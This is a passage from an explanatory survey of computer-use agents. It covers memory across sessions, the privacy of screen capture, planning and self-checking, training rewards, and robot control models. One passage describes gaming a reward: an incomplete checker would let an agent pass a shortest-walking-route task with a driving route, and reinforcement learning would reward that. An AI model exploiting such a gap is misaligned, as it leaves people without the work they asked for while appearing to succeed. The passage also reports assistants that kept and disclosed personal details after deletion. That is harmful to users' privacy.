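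These training results come from a model with eight billion parameters. A frontier model with a million-token window might keep track of five receipts from its history alone. With 200 similar receipts, a status list would probably still help, because updating one entry takes a few tokens and is less error-prone than working out the status of all 200 from old screenshots.

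## What can an agent carry over between sessions?

An agent's session memory usually disappears when its task ends, while cross-session memory keeps information from earlier tasks for use in later ones. In one test of phone requests that depend on the user's past activity, cross-session memory tripled the share that GPT-5.5 completed. But records that fit a new task badly can make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory.

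An agent can store four kinds of things:

- **Past trajectories:** recordings of earlier tasks.
- **Reusable procedures:** steps that apply to many tasks, such as how to add a transition to any slide.
- **Facts about an application:** for example, that the transition settings are in the right sidebar.
- **The user's habits and history:** which calendar app she uses, or which meeting she created yesterday.

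*Raven* (2026), a framework for running several agents together, stores user profiles separately from "cases". A case records what the task was for, what the agent tried, a reusable insight and an estimated quality score. Failed attempts can be useful too, and *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between learning shortcuts from successful attempts and learning from failed ones which errors to avoid.

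### From a screen to a memory and back

A user might ask an agent to "modify the group meeting time" without saying which meeting or what time. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MemU-Bench*, use requests like this to test phone agents. In this case the agent has to find out that the meeting on 7 May should move to 4 p.m. on 6 May. Suppose the new time came in a text message. The researchers' own method, AppMem, would work as follows:

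1. **Writing.** While the user is on the phone, a model goes through the screenshots and actions ten at a time. For each app it writes an entry with the event, exact details such as names and numbers, the start and end times, and whether the activity is finished. Here it would note the meeting's new date and time.
2. **Indexing.** The harness files the entry under the messaging app. If the latest entry for that app is unfinished, the model merges the two, so an interrupted activity stays in one place.
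3. **Retrieving.** When the request arrives, the model guesses which apps matter, reads only their entries and extracts the relevant details. If something is still missing, it tries other apps, for up to three rounds.
4. **Using.** The harness adds the result to the prompt, and the agent edits the calendar as if the user had given the full instruction.

With the open model Qwen3.5-397B, the memory grew to about 8,800 tokens, but only about 100 of them reached the prompt at the last stage. A standard similarity search, which picks the three entries closest in meaning to the request, worked less well, lowering the model's completion rate from 52.5% to 43.2%.

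### What summaries did for vague requests

The benchmark has 118 vague requests and 29 phone histories of 100 to 800 steps each. People acted out the histories from outlines, with accidental touches, interruptions and long gaps. Each model either received no history, summarized the history as it went along, or used AppMem. The table shows the share of requests completed.

| Model | No history | Summary | AppMem |
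|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.7% | 67.0% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4% | 40.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 13.6% | 35.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.2% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| MAI-UI-8B (specialised) | 5.1% | 6.8% | 22.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (specialised) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 7.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B (specialised) | 1.7% | 1.7% | 11.9% |

Summaries nearly tripled the results of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but no agent trained specifically to operate screens gained more than two tasks. Liu and colleagues suspect that this training weakened the agents' ability to process long text. Their size also matters, since all three have only eight billion parameters. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, gained seven tasks from summaries, so specialisation probably explains some of the gap with GPT-5.5, but not most of it. The specialised agents could operate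 the apps. MAI-UI-8B scored 55 points higher when the instructions were explicit.

An agent can also complete a vague request by searching through apps until it finds the answer, because the test phone still contains the messages and files from the history. The researchers therefore also report a score that penalises detours:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{h_i}{\max(a_i, h_i)}$$

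Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $c_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 otherwise, $h_i$ is the number of steps a person took, and $a_i$ is the number the agent took. An agent that succeeds in 30 steps where a person needed 15 earns half a point. GPT-5.5 scored 15.7% without history, 57.6% with summaries and 66.9% with AppMem.

When agents used summaries, most failures came from missing information. In a manual review, 57.6% of all tasks failed because the retrieved information was insufficient, and 6.8% failed even though the agent had the information it needed. In one case, the summary kept a person's name but not the phone number, so the agent had to look the number up again.

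Asking the user is a simple alternative. Qwen3.5 completed 39.0% of the tasks when it had no history but could ask the user for rough hints, slightly more than with summaries. However, it took more steps, and real users may not remember the hints.

These results probably overstate how well such memories would work in daily life. The researchers planted the answer to each request somewhere in the history, and the longest history has only about 800 steps. Most models were also run only once.

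### When old screenshots help and when they distract

Recordings of earlier tasks serve a different purpose, which is to show an agent how to do something. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, a workshop paper from June 2026, tested whether old screenshots do this. They ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, on 316 OSWorld tasks and sorted its failures into four kinds:

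- **Cognitive failure:** the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished.
- **Misread screen:** the agent thinks, for example, that a dialog is open when it isn't.
- **Hidden operation:** the agent doesn't find a command that isn't visible on the screen.
- **Grounding error:** the agent chooses the right visible target but misses it.

The percentages below are shares of all tasks, and one task can have several kinds of failure.

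| Memory | Success | Cognitive | Misread screen | Hidden operation | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots reduced cognitive failures but increased hidden-operation failures and grounding errors. Choi and colleagues argue that a full screen helps the agent recognise its situation but fills the prompt with irrelevant windows and icons.

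This explanation fits one task, in which the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to the first slide of a presentation. The transition settings were behind an icon in the right sidebar. Without memory, the agent guessed that they were in the Slide menu at the top. With a full screenshot from an earlier task, it looked for the correct icon but clicked in the wrong place. With a crop of the sidebar, it clicked the icon.

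Action-Grounded Visual Memory (AGMem) stores screenshot crops that show what an action changed. To make each crop, the harness compares the screenshots before and after the action, draws a box around the changed pixels, and expands the box to the smallest window, panel or dialog that contains them. Each memory consists of the crop, the action and a label for the subtask. The memories come from AgentNet, a published collection of recorded computer tasks, so the agent learns from recordings it didn't make.

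Before a task starts, a model divides it into subtasks, and the harness selects recordings that cover them. At each step, the harness searches only those recordings for the five memories closest to the agent's current subtask and the part of the screen that last changed, weighting text and image equally.

A separate store contains mistakes paired with the steps that corrected them. Before each action, another model checks whether the agent has made a mistake. If it has, the harness blocks the action and retrieves examples of recovery from similar mistakes. In one task, the agent had to stream a video in the media player VLC. It missed the Play button and assumed it had finished. With the recovery store, it pressed Ctrl+N to reopen the dialog and completed the task.

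AGMem raised the success rate by 6.8 points over full screenshots, a relative gain of a third, and by 8.9 points over no memory. Most of the improvement over full screenshots came from cropping. The narrower retrieval and the recovery store added only 1.4 points, or about four tasks, which could be due to chance. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, the agent completed one of 50 tasks whichever memory it had.

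The rates for each type of failure are less reliable than the success rates because a language model assigned the failure labels. With full screenshots, 79.6% of tasks failed, and the model found a hidden-operation failure in 78.8% of all tasks, which is nearly every task that failed. AGMem cut misread screens by more than half compared with cropping alone, but barely more tasks succeeded. Either those tasks then failed for other reasons or the labels don't identify causes well. A stronger model might also ignore irrelevant parts of a screenshot more easily than GPT-5.4-mini did.

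### When stored knowledge is wrong for the task

Even a recording of a successful run can make an agent perform worse. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a phone agent 42 recordings of successful runs. For 22 test tasks, the recordings included a run of the same kind of task with different details, such as another contact or amount. The agent completed 63.6% of these tasks without memory, but only 9.1% when it replayed the old run exactly, because it entered the old details.

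Loosely related recordings also hurt performance. On 48 tasks where the memory held only recordings of other tasks from the same app, adding them to the prompt lowered the success rate from 39.6% to 25.0%.

DeltaReplay decides separately how to handle each recorded step. If the screen matches and the step contains no details from the old task, the harness repeats it without calling the model. If the step contains old details, the harness replaces them, so "Wi-Fi off" can become "Wi-Fi on". Otherwise it ignores the recording and lets the agent decide. This raised success to 86.4% on the 22 similar tasks and kept it at 41.7% on the 48 loosely related ones. The harness used the benchmark's own labels to find related recordings, but a real assistant would have to find them from the user's request.

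Recordings also go out of date when an app update moves or removes a button. DeltaReplay leaves such steps to the agent, but Bai and colleagues didn't test it on different versions of an app. An outdated note about an interface may be harder to detect than an outdated recorded click. If a note says a setting is in a certain menu and an update moves it elsewhere, the agent has no old screen to compare with the new one.

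An agent can also draw a false lesson from its own attempts, such as a keyboard shortcut that doesn't exist, or generalize too far from a user's habits. If a user files several dinners as social expenses, an agent might remember each one accurately but conclude that all dinners belong in that category, and so misfile a dinner with a client.

### Having people check the memory

In *VerificAgent*, a Microsoft study, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) had people correct an agent's memory before the agent relied on it. The agent started with notes from experts and practised on 50 office tasks, and a model extracted lessons from each attempt. Reviewers then removed or corrected false entries, including shortcuts that didn't work. Finally, the researchers froze the memory so the agent could no longer change it.

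On 36 PowerPoint tasks, OpenAI's computer-use-preview model succeeded in 25% without memory, 47.2% with the unchecked memory and about 52% with the checked one. Most of the gain came from the unchecked memory, and some of that may be due to the experts' notes. Checking added about two tasks. Judging by the published percentages, it reduced the model's failures across PowerPoint, Word and Excel from 41 to 36. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model, improved from zero to four Excel tasks, but there were only ten.

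Checking the memory had a limited effect because an agent with correct knowledge can still act incorrectly. With the unchecked memory, missing or false knowledge caused 16 of computer-use-preview's 41 failures (39%). After the review, all remaining failures came from turning knowledge into a plan or from carrying out the plan.

Experienced reviewers needed about 8.4 seconds per entry with software that highlighted suspicious phrases, compared with 72 seconds using a spreadsheet. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that an agent in constant use may produce thousands of entries a day, and even with the software, reviewing 1,000 would take more than two hours. Reviewers can also miss errors or add their own preferences.

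Human review makes most sense for procedures that many people will use, such as a company's instructions for its expense system, because one correction helps every user. The review can also catch instructions that an attacker has planted. Freezing the memory prevents new false lessons, but it also keeps entries that later become outdated, so someone has to review it again after each major update. Few people would check a history of their own phone use this way.

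### The privacy cost of remembering the screen

A system such as AppMem has to record the screen to remember what a user did, and the screen also shows passwords, medical letters and messages from people who never agreed to be recorded. The details that make a memory useful are often sensitive. For example, AppMem's instructions to the model list verification codes among the information to save.

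OpenAI announced a comparable product for Macs, Chronicle, on 20 April 2026, as Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex, a Recall-like memory feature* (2026) reported. It captures the screen to give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, information about what the user has been working on. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Chronicle*, users must switch the feature on and can pause it. Selected screenshots go to OpenAI's servers for processing and aren't kept afterwards unless the law requires it. The Mac deletes captures older than six hours, but only while Chronicle is running.

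The written memories are stored on the Mac as unencrypted text files that other programs can read. They persist indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*. Deleting the screenshots gives only partial protection, because a text memory can contain the same account number or private message.

One way to reduce the exposure is to keep everything on the user's machine. *Activity Frames* (2026) does this and leaves typed text out of its memory documents by default, though anyone with access to the unencrypted machine could still read the captures. Another is to remove sensitive details before a remote model receives them. In an example from *Minim* (2026), a user wants help with an email while a notification shows a verification code. A local model replaces the code with a placeholder and leaves the email readable.

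This kind of filter works only if the task is known. The code is irrelevant to the email but essential if the user is logging in, and *CAPED* (2026) also treats privacy as dependent on context. A long-term memory has no single task to filter by. Codes could expire after a few minutes, but addresses and phone numbers remain useful, and sensitive, for years.

Users may also find it hard to see or delete what a company has stored. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the chat memories of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika with invented personal details. The memory pages visible to users showed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted all chats and memories and waited 48 hours, every assistant still revealed some of the details, including health information in some cases. In a separate test, Gemini disclosed stored details in emails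 to another person at a rate of 31.9%. The tests used typed conversations, so they don't measure how well products such as Chronicle delete memories of a screen. However, a person's screen usually shows more in a day than they type into a chat.

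## How does an agent plan, check and correct its work?

An agent that clicks accurately and remembers its task still has to choose the right actions and notice when one goes wrong. On long tasks, even a small error rate matters a great deal. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes a task of $n$ steps with probability

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish 74% of 30-step tasks but only 4% of 318-step tasks. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that tasks in the original benchmark took about 30 steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on the new tasks when it took one action at a time.

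Opus 4.7 did better on the long tasks than this formula predicts. Its 78.0% score on OSWorld-Verified corresponds to a success rate of about 99.2% per step over 30 steps. At that rate it would finish 7% of 318-step tasks, but it finished 13.9% of the long tasks. The comparison is rough, since the long tasks also differ in kind, but there are good reasons to expect a gap.

One is that agents can repair some errors. If an agent errs at a rate $\epsilon$ per step and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the formula becomes

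$$P = \bigl(1 - \epsilon(1 - r)\bigr)^n$$

With a 1% error rate, an agent that repairs half its errors finishes 20% of 318-step tasks, and one that repairs 80% finishes 53%.

Errors also cluster. An agent that clicks a dead button 27 times has repeated a single mistake. If 1% of steps were wrong but the errors came in runs of ten, a new run would start at only about 0.1% of steps, and 73% of 318-step attempts would contain no errors.

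Finally, tasks vary in length. If half took 100 steps and half took 536, the average would still be 318, but an agent that got each step right 99% of the time would finish about 19% of the tasks.

### Deciding one step at a time

The simplest agents observe, decide and act in a loop, without a written plan. The interface only has to provide a current view and a way to act. These agents can respond to surprises immediately, but they can lose track of the goal.

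*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more computation at each step helps. The same open model, gpt-oss-120b, proposed several actions at each step, and the agent carried out the one proposed most often. The tests used imitation websites (WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks) and real ones (Online-Mind2Web, 300 tasks).

| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
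|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Twenty proposals used about 19 times as many tokens as one and made the agent worse on real websites. Lee and colleagues suspect that proposals with the same meaning but different wording split the vote. The size of the decline is uncertain because the Online-Mind2Web figures come from single runs graded by a language model.

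Asking the model to judge five proposals, instead of counting votes, raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%. The gain on WebArena-Lite was only 0.4 points. Ten judgments per step did better on both benchmarks, but twenty did worse than ten. The judge sometimes rejected a correct action that appeared in nearly all the proposals.

Lee and colleagues therefore call the judge only when the proposals disagree. One of their measures is the margin between the shares of votes for the two most popular actions:

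$$\Delta = p_1 - p_2$$

If ten votes split nine to one, the margin between the top two options is 0.8 and the agent can follow the majority. If they split four, three and three, the margin is 0.1 and a judgment is worth the extra computation. Adding a judgment only when the margin is small improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than extra computation at every step.

Disagreement usually peaked at pivotal decisions, and failed attempts had higher or more frequent peaks. This is indirect evidence that an agent makes most of its errors at a few difficult steps.

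### Managers, planners and workers

Dividing a task between two roles gives an agent an explicit plan. Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent S2*, use this procedure:

1. A manager model reads the instruction and the screen and lists the subtasks.
2. A worker model takes the first subtask and chooses actions one at a time until it reports success or failure.
3. The manager looks at the new screen and rewrites the list of remaining subtasks.
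4. The worker starts on the next subtask, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

In one task, the user wanted to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", but no setting had exactly that name. The manager revised its plan, and the agent found the right setting. This design works only if the interface shows whether a subtask has succeeded. Otherwise, the manager will plan from a false report.

On 65 OSWorld tasks, rewriting the plan after every subtask worked better than rewriting it only after failures. It raised the success rate by 4.6 percentage points with a limit of 15 steps and by 6.2 points with a limit of 50, which amounts to only three and four more tasks completed.

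*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner and an executor separately. For the request "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner first writes two steps: open the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor turns the first step into a click. Once the page has loaded, the planner can add the person's name to the plan, which then also serves as a memory. This version of the agent reads the page's HTML instead of a screenshot, so it needs a page with usable code.

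The table shows results on WebArena-Lite. Both roles use versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained, one plan per task | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

A plan that doesn't fit the website can make an agent perform worse. The untrained planner lowered the trained executor's score by 13 points, and Erdogan and colleagues think its poor plans confused the executor. Replanning after every action raised the trained executor's score by about 10 points, although the planner used for this had also received extra training examples. Replanning this often is slow, so Erdogan and colleagues suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

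### Looking ahead and going back

An agent can also predict what an action will do before taking it. This requires a world model, which Hu and colleagues define as a learned model that predicts how an interface will change, including outcomes and likely failures. The agent lists a few possible actions, predicts the screen after each, scores the predictions against the goal and carries out the best action. Before submitting an expense claim, for example, it might predict that "Submit" will lock the form while "Save draft" will leave it open for corrections.

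Looking ahead is safe because the agent tries nothing on the live system, but it works only if the agent can predict the outcome from what it sees. For example, a screenshot won't show that a server is about to reject the vendor's code. Longer predictions also quickly become unreliable. If each predicted screen is right 90% of the time, all five screens in a sequence are right only 59% of the time.

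In search with backtracking, the agent takes an action instead of predicting its result. It then inspects the result and returns to the earlier state if the result looks unpromising. Three options at each of five steps give up to 243 paths, so a search program has to concentrate on the most promising ones.

To backtrack, an agent must be able to undo everything its action changed. Ctrl+Z may reverse an edit to a document, and a browser's Back button may return to the previous page, but neither cancels an order. Restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine brings back its files and open programs, but can't recall a message that has reached another server. Search that relies on backtracking therefore suits test machines and reversible edits much better than live accounts.

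### When new messages overtake the plan

A good plan can also become wrong when the facts behind it change. In the purchase-order task in *OSWORLD 2.0*, the manager keeps changing the rules while the agent fills in the form. One message reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. Another raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor to CenTech Solutions.

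Suppose the agent has rejected a $1,500 laptop from CenTech and approved an $800 monitor from the old vendor, and changes to the rules then make both decisions wrong. A manager model that revises only the remaining subtasks would leave those decisions in place, and a status record such as ATMem's would show both rows as finished. The agent needs to remember which rule each decision relied on so that it can reopen the affected rows when a rule changes.

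Agents seldom planned, checked and corrected their work well. XLANG Lab found that they treated messages as unimportant, and that once an early decision was part of the plan, they often didn't fully correct it in light of later evidence.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feedback blindness" for the tendency to repeat an old plan despite new results. It suggests that the harness make the model acknowledge the latest result before planning again. It also proposes a slower second loop that checks whether the goal itself needs revision and consults a person if necessary. These proposals are sensible, but the paper bases them on control theory and doesn't test them on this kind of task.

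### Checking the result

In control theory, a system corrects itself by comparing its output with a target. Wang and colleagues write the correction as

$$u(t) = K\bigl(r(t) - y(t)\bigr)$$

where $r(t)$ is the target, $y(t)$ is the actual output and $K$ sets the strength of the correction. A system that never measures $y(t)$ can't correct itself, so its errors usually accumulate. For an agent, the measurement is whatever it looks at after acting.

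Agents spend little effort on correction. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, recovery and repair together took less than 7% of every model's effort. Opus 4.7 spent less than 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. XLANG Lab sees this as a clear opportunity for improvement, but the percentage is hard to interpret because an agent that makes few mistakes needs few repairs. MiniMax M3 spent the most on them but completed only 4.6% of the tasks.

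What the agent checks probably matters more than how long it spends checking. In one task, Opus 4.7 was asked to rebuild a metal bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. Over 202 steps it revised its model several times, compared it with a reference picture and confirmed that the exported file existed. The bracket looked right, but the agent needed to measure it to find that the main cylinder had the wrong diameter. This error was part of the reason the agent scored only 0.35.

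The check that takes the least effort is to compare the new screen with the expected one. For example, before clicking Save, the agent notes that the dialog should close, then looks at the next screenshot to see whether it did. Agent S2 once saw that it had failed to select a paragraph by pointing, so it switched to a tool that locates the paragraph's first and last words. But small errors can be hard to see in a screenshot. *OpenComputer* gives the example of an agent that types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which can look almost correct.

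An agent can catch this kind of mistake by reopening the file or record and comparing each saved value with the instruction. It needs access to the stored data, either on screen or through code. *OpenComputer*'s scoring programs, or checkers, use LibreOffice's programming interface, browser debugging tools and the databases where applications keep their settings.

A second model can also judge the work. On 120 completed attempts, *OpenComputer*'s judge agreed with human reviewers 95 times, while the checkers agreed 113 times. The judge could request more screenshots but still missed small errors in the underlying data. A model judge is still useful for visual questions, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. *OpenComputer* left 17 such tasks out of its benchmark because programs couldn't check them reliably. An auditor model that can open files, like the one in LongHorizon-Harness,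 can judge the stored result directly.

### When to ask the user

No amount of checking supplies information that only the user has. One way to decide whether to ask is to compare the cost of an interruption, $c$, with the expected cost of a wrong guess:

$$qL > c$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the guess is wrong and $L$ is the loss if it is. If a guess has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake would take an hour to fix, the expected loss is six minutes, so it is worth asking a question that takes one minute to answer. $L$ is larger before a step that can't be undone, so the agent should ask more readily.

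*OSWORLD 2.0* describes a visa application in which one agent completed all nine questionnaires, noticed a $6,000 shortfall and asked for an updated certificate before signing. The new file had a random name, was in a hidden folder and showed the same account number, period and deposit date as the old one, so the agent asked again before continuing. It couldn't tell from the files alone whether the certificate was genuine, but it recognized that submitting it was risky.

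### Training agents to plan and recover

The most direct way to teach these skills is to train agents on recordings of people at work. OpenCUA, an open project, does this with AgentNet, the collection that also supplied AGMem's memories. In Erdogan and colleagues' tests without a planner, just 1,113 training examples raised the executor's success rate from 9.9% to 36.4%. Another 923 generated recordings added only 0.6 percentage points, while training the planner brought much larger gains.

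GPT-4o generated the planner's training data. For each recording of a successful task, it wrote the plan that the recording seemed to follow. It then produced 10,000 similar pairs of requests and plans in under an hour. But recordings of successful tasks contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

Reinforcement learning exposes the agent to its own mistakes. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training over many rounds of interaction in isolated environments (sandboxes), where failed attempts do no lasting damage. The developers also merged the parameters of agents that had specialised in different kinds of work. The resulting model scored 68.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 45.3% on the command-line benchmark Terminal Bench. According to the report, these scores suggest that training for screen use carries over to other work. The scores alone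 don't show how much of the result came from that training rather than the underlying model.

Training at this scale needs thousands of tasks, each with a starting state and a way to score the result. *OpenComputer* generates both:

1. A coding agent writes a checker for each application and tests it on the real program.
2. A strong computer-use agent tries about 15 fairly easy tasks per application. A language model judges the results, and the system repairs the checker where the disagreement is the checker's fault.
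3. A model proposes realistic tasks without first looking at what the checkers can test. The system drops tasks that are too simple or hard to set up, and extends the checkers where necessary.
4. The system creates the files and settings for each remaining task.

*OpenComputer* has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, with an average of 6.9 checks per task. The reward is the share of checks that pass. The paper tests existing agents and reports no training run, so it doesn't show whether training on these tasks improves agents. Its results suggest that a good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified but 5.7% on *OpenComputer*, and EvoCUA-8B scored 46.1% and 10.9%. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5.4, which scored 75.0% and 68.3%.

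### When the reward is wrong

A faulty checker does more damage in training than in a benchmark, because the model learns from the checker's errors. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task and only the first succeeds. If the checker rejects the first and accepts only the second, GRPO gives the second an advantage of +1.73 and the first −0.58, so training makes the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

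Newly generated checkers often make mistakes. In 450 test runs, *OpenComputer*'s checkers disagreed with the language model's verdict 159 times, and the checker was wrong in 76 of those. The system repaired 68 of the 76 within three rounds. On a separate set of 120 attempts, the checkers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. This process can still miss mistakes that the checker and the language model share, because it looks for disagreement between them.

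A checker can also be correct but incomplete. *OSWORLD 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, with a check that tests only the places along the way. An agent could pass with a driving route, and reinforcement learning would reward that behavior. Hu and colleagues warn that rewards a program can verify may still be incomplete or open to manipulation. Adding checks helps, but training only on tasks that programs can score may leave agents weak at visual or open-ended work.

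### Better models or better harnesses?

The two have improved together, so the most useful comparisons change one and keep the other fixed. The OSWorld 2.0 rows show the share of tasks completed in full.

| Benchmark | Held fixed | Changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, 50 steps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's set-up to Agent S2 | 26.0% → 34.5% |
| OSWorld, 50 steps | Agent S2 | GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% → 34.5% |
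| OSWorld 2.0 | Opus 4.7 | Single actions to batches | 13.9% → 18.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Opus 4.8 | Single actions to batches | 18.5% → 20.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Single actions | Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 13.9% → 18.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Batches | Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 18.2% → 20.6% |

In these tests, changing the harness helped about as much as changing the model. In Agashe and colleagues' results, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.7% in Agent S2, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's set-up. But Agent S2 also adds a 72-billion-parameter model that locates targets, so the gain can't be attributed to the harness alone. The OSWorld 2.0 differences are only two to five tasks out of 108.

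Over longer periods, better models seem to have contributed much more than better harnesses, the programs built around models. Agent S2's 34.5% was a record in April 2025. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on the corrected benchmark as a single model working from screenshots, and the best system with a larger harness was only about four points ahead. No harness comparison here shows a gain close to 50 points. The two contributions can't be entirely separated, because developers can train models to plan and check without a separate manager or judge.

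Harnesses could still help more on long tasks, where an overlooked message or unchecked value can ruin hours of work. LongHorizon-Harness, for example, improved Opus 4.7's performance without changing the model.

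## How does a language model control a robot?

A language model produces text, but a robot's motors need a steady stream of numbers. On a computer, the harness can turn "click here" into a single system call. No single call carries out "pick up the sponge", so developers have to build or train something that converts that instruction into motion.

### Choosing from a list of skills

SayCan is an early method from Google for a wheeled kitchen robot with one arm. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, defined 551 short skills for the robot, such as "find a sponge". A language model on its own may propose something impossible. If someone has spilled a drink, it might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. SayCan therefore scores each skill $k$ by two factors:

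$$\text{score}(k) = p(k \text{ is useful} \mid \text{request}) \times p(k \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

The first factor comes from the language model. The harness gives it the request and the start of an answer, "I would: 1.", and computes the probability that each skill's description comes next. The second factor comes from a separate network trained on attempts rewarded 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its output approximates the chance that the skill will work from where the robot is now.

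Suppose someone has spilled a drink, the sponge is out of sight and an apple is right in front of the robot. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Useful | Likely to succeed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The language model alone would choose "pick up the sponge", and the robot would try to grasp the sponge before reaching it. "Find a sponge" has the highest combined score, so the robot does that first. Once it has reached the sponge, the harness adds the finished skill to the prompt and scores every skill again. If "pick up the sponge" now has a usefulness of 0.7 and a 0.8 chance of success, its combined score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is the highest. The cycle continues until "done" has the highest score.

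In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 requests, compared with 67% without the second factor. The gap was widest on the 11 requests that tested whether the system accounted for the robot's current situation. It planned seven of these correctly with the second factor and two without it.

SayCan was better at planning than at moving the robot. The robot carried out 74% of the requests in the mock kitchen but only 60% in a real one, although its plans there were nearly as good. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them. The system had no reliable way to detect that a skill had failed. Because the language model only picked the skill, what it had learned from text could not affect how the arm moved.

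### Writing movements as text

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) took models that answer questions about images and trained them to output robot movements. They called the result a vision-language-action model, and the name is still used.

Each RT-2 action is a string of eight whole numbers. One says whether to end the task, three give the gripper's change in position, three give its rotation, and one sets how far it opens. The system divides the range of each movement dimension into 256 equal intervals and assigns a token to each interval. Over a range of 50 centimetres, one interval is

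$$\frac{500\text{ mm}}{256} \approx 1.95\text{ mm}$$

wide, so rounding to the middle of an interval costs at most about 1 millimetre. The 50 centimetres are only an illustration. RT-2's numbers are displacements from the gripper's current position, and a narrower range gives finer steps, such as 0.4 millimetres over 10 centimetres. The robot can also correct a small error when it sees the next camera image.

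Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on the robot recordings mixed with images and questions from the web, and it applied some of the general knowledge from the web data to robot tasks. It could put an object on a particular icon, although the robot recordings contained no such task. When prompted to reason first, it identified a rock as a possible hammer. But its physical skills were limited to those in the recordings, which came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months.

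Speed was a bigger problem than rounding. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on cloud hardware and produced one to three actions a second. A version with five billion parameters produced about five actions a second. The model generates the eight tokens for each action one after another, so 50 actions a second would require 400 tokens a second for a single arm.

### A second of movement at once

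The robotics company Physical Intelligence took a different approach in its π series. The first model, *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), outputs a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, as continuous numbers. Each chunk has 50 actions, or one second of movement on a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

*RoboQuest* (2026) uses a later model, π0.5, to control a simulated robot. Each chunk has 20 actions of 12 numbers each and also covers one second. Six of the 12 numbers move and turn the gripper, one opens or closes it, three drive the wheeled base and two position the torso. RT-2's method would need 240 tokens for the same second.

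To produce a chunk, π0 uses flow matching, a technique also common in image generation. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a plausible movement. In training, the developers take a recorded chunk $A$ and random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and blend them:

$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded movement. The straight line from one to the other has the direction $A - \epsilon$. A network $v$ receives the blend and the observation $o$ (camera images, instruction and joint angles) and learns to predict that direction by minimising

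$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v(A^\tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Black and colleagues print the difference the other way round, but their own update rule needs this sign, which *πR²* (2026) also uses. To generate a new movement, the model starts from fresh noise and repeats this update ten times:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^\tau + 0.1\,v(A^\tau, o)$$

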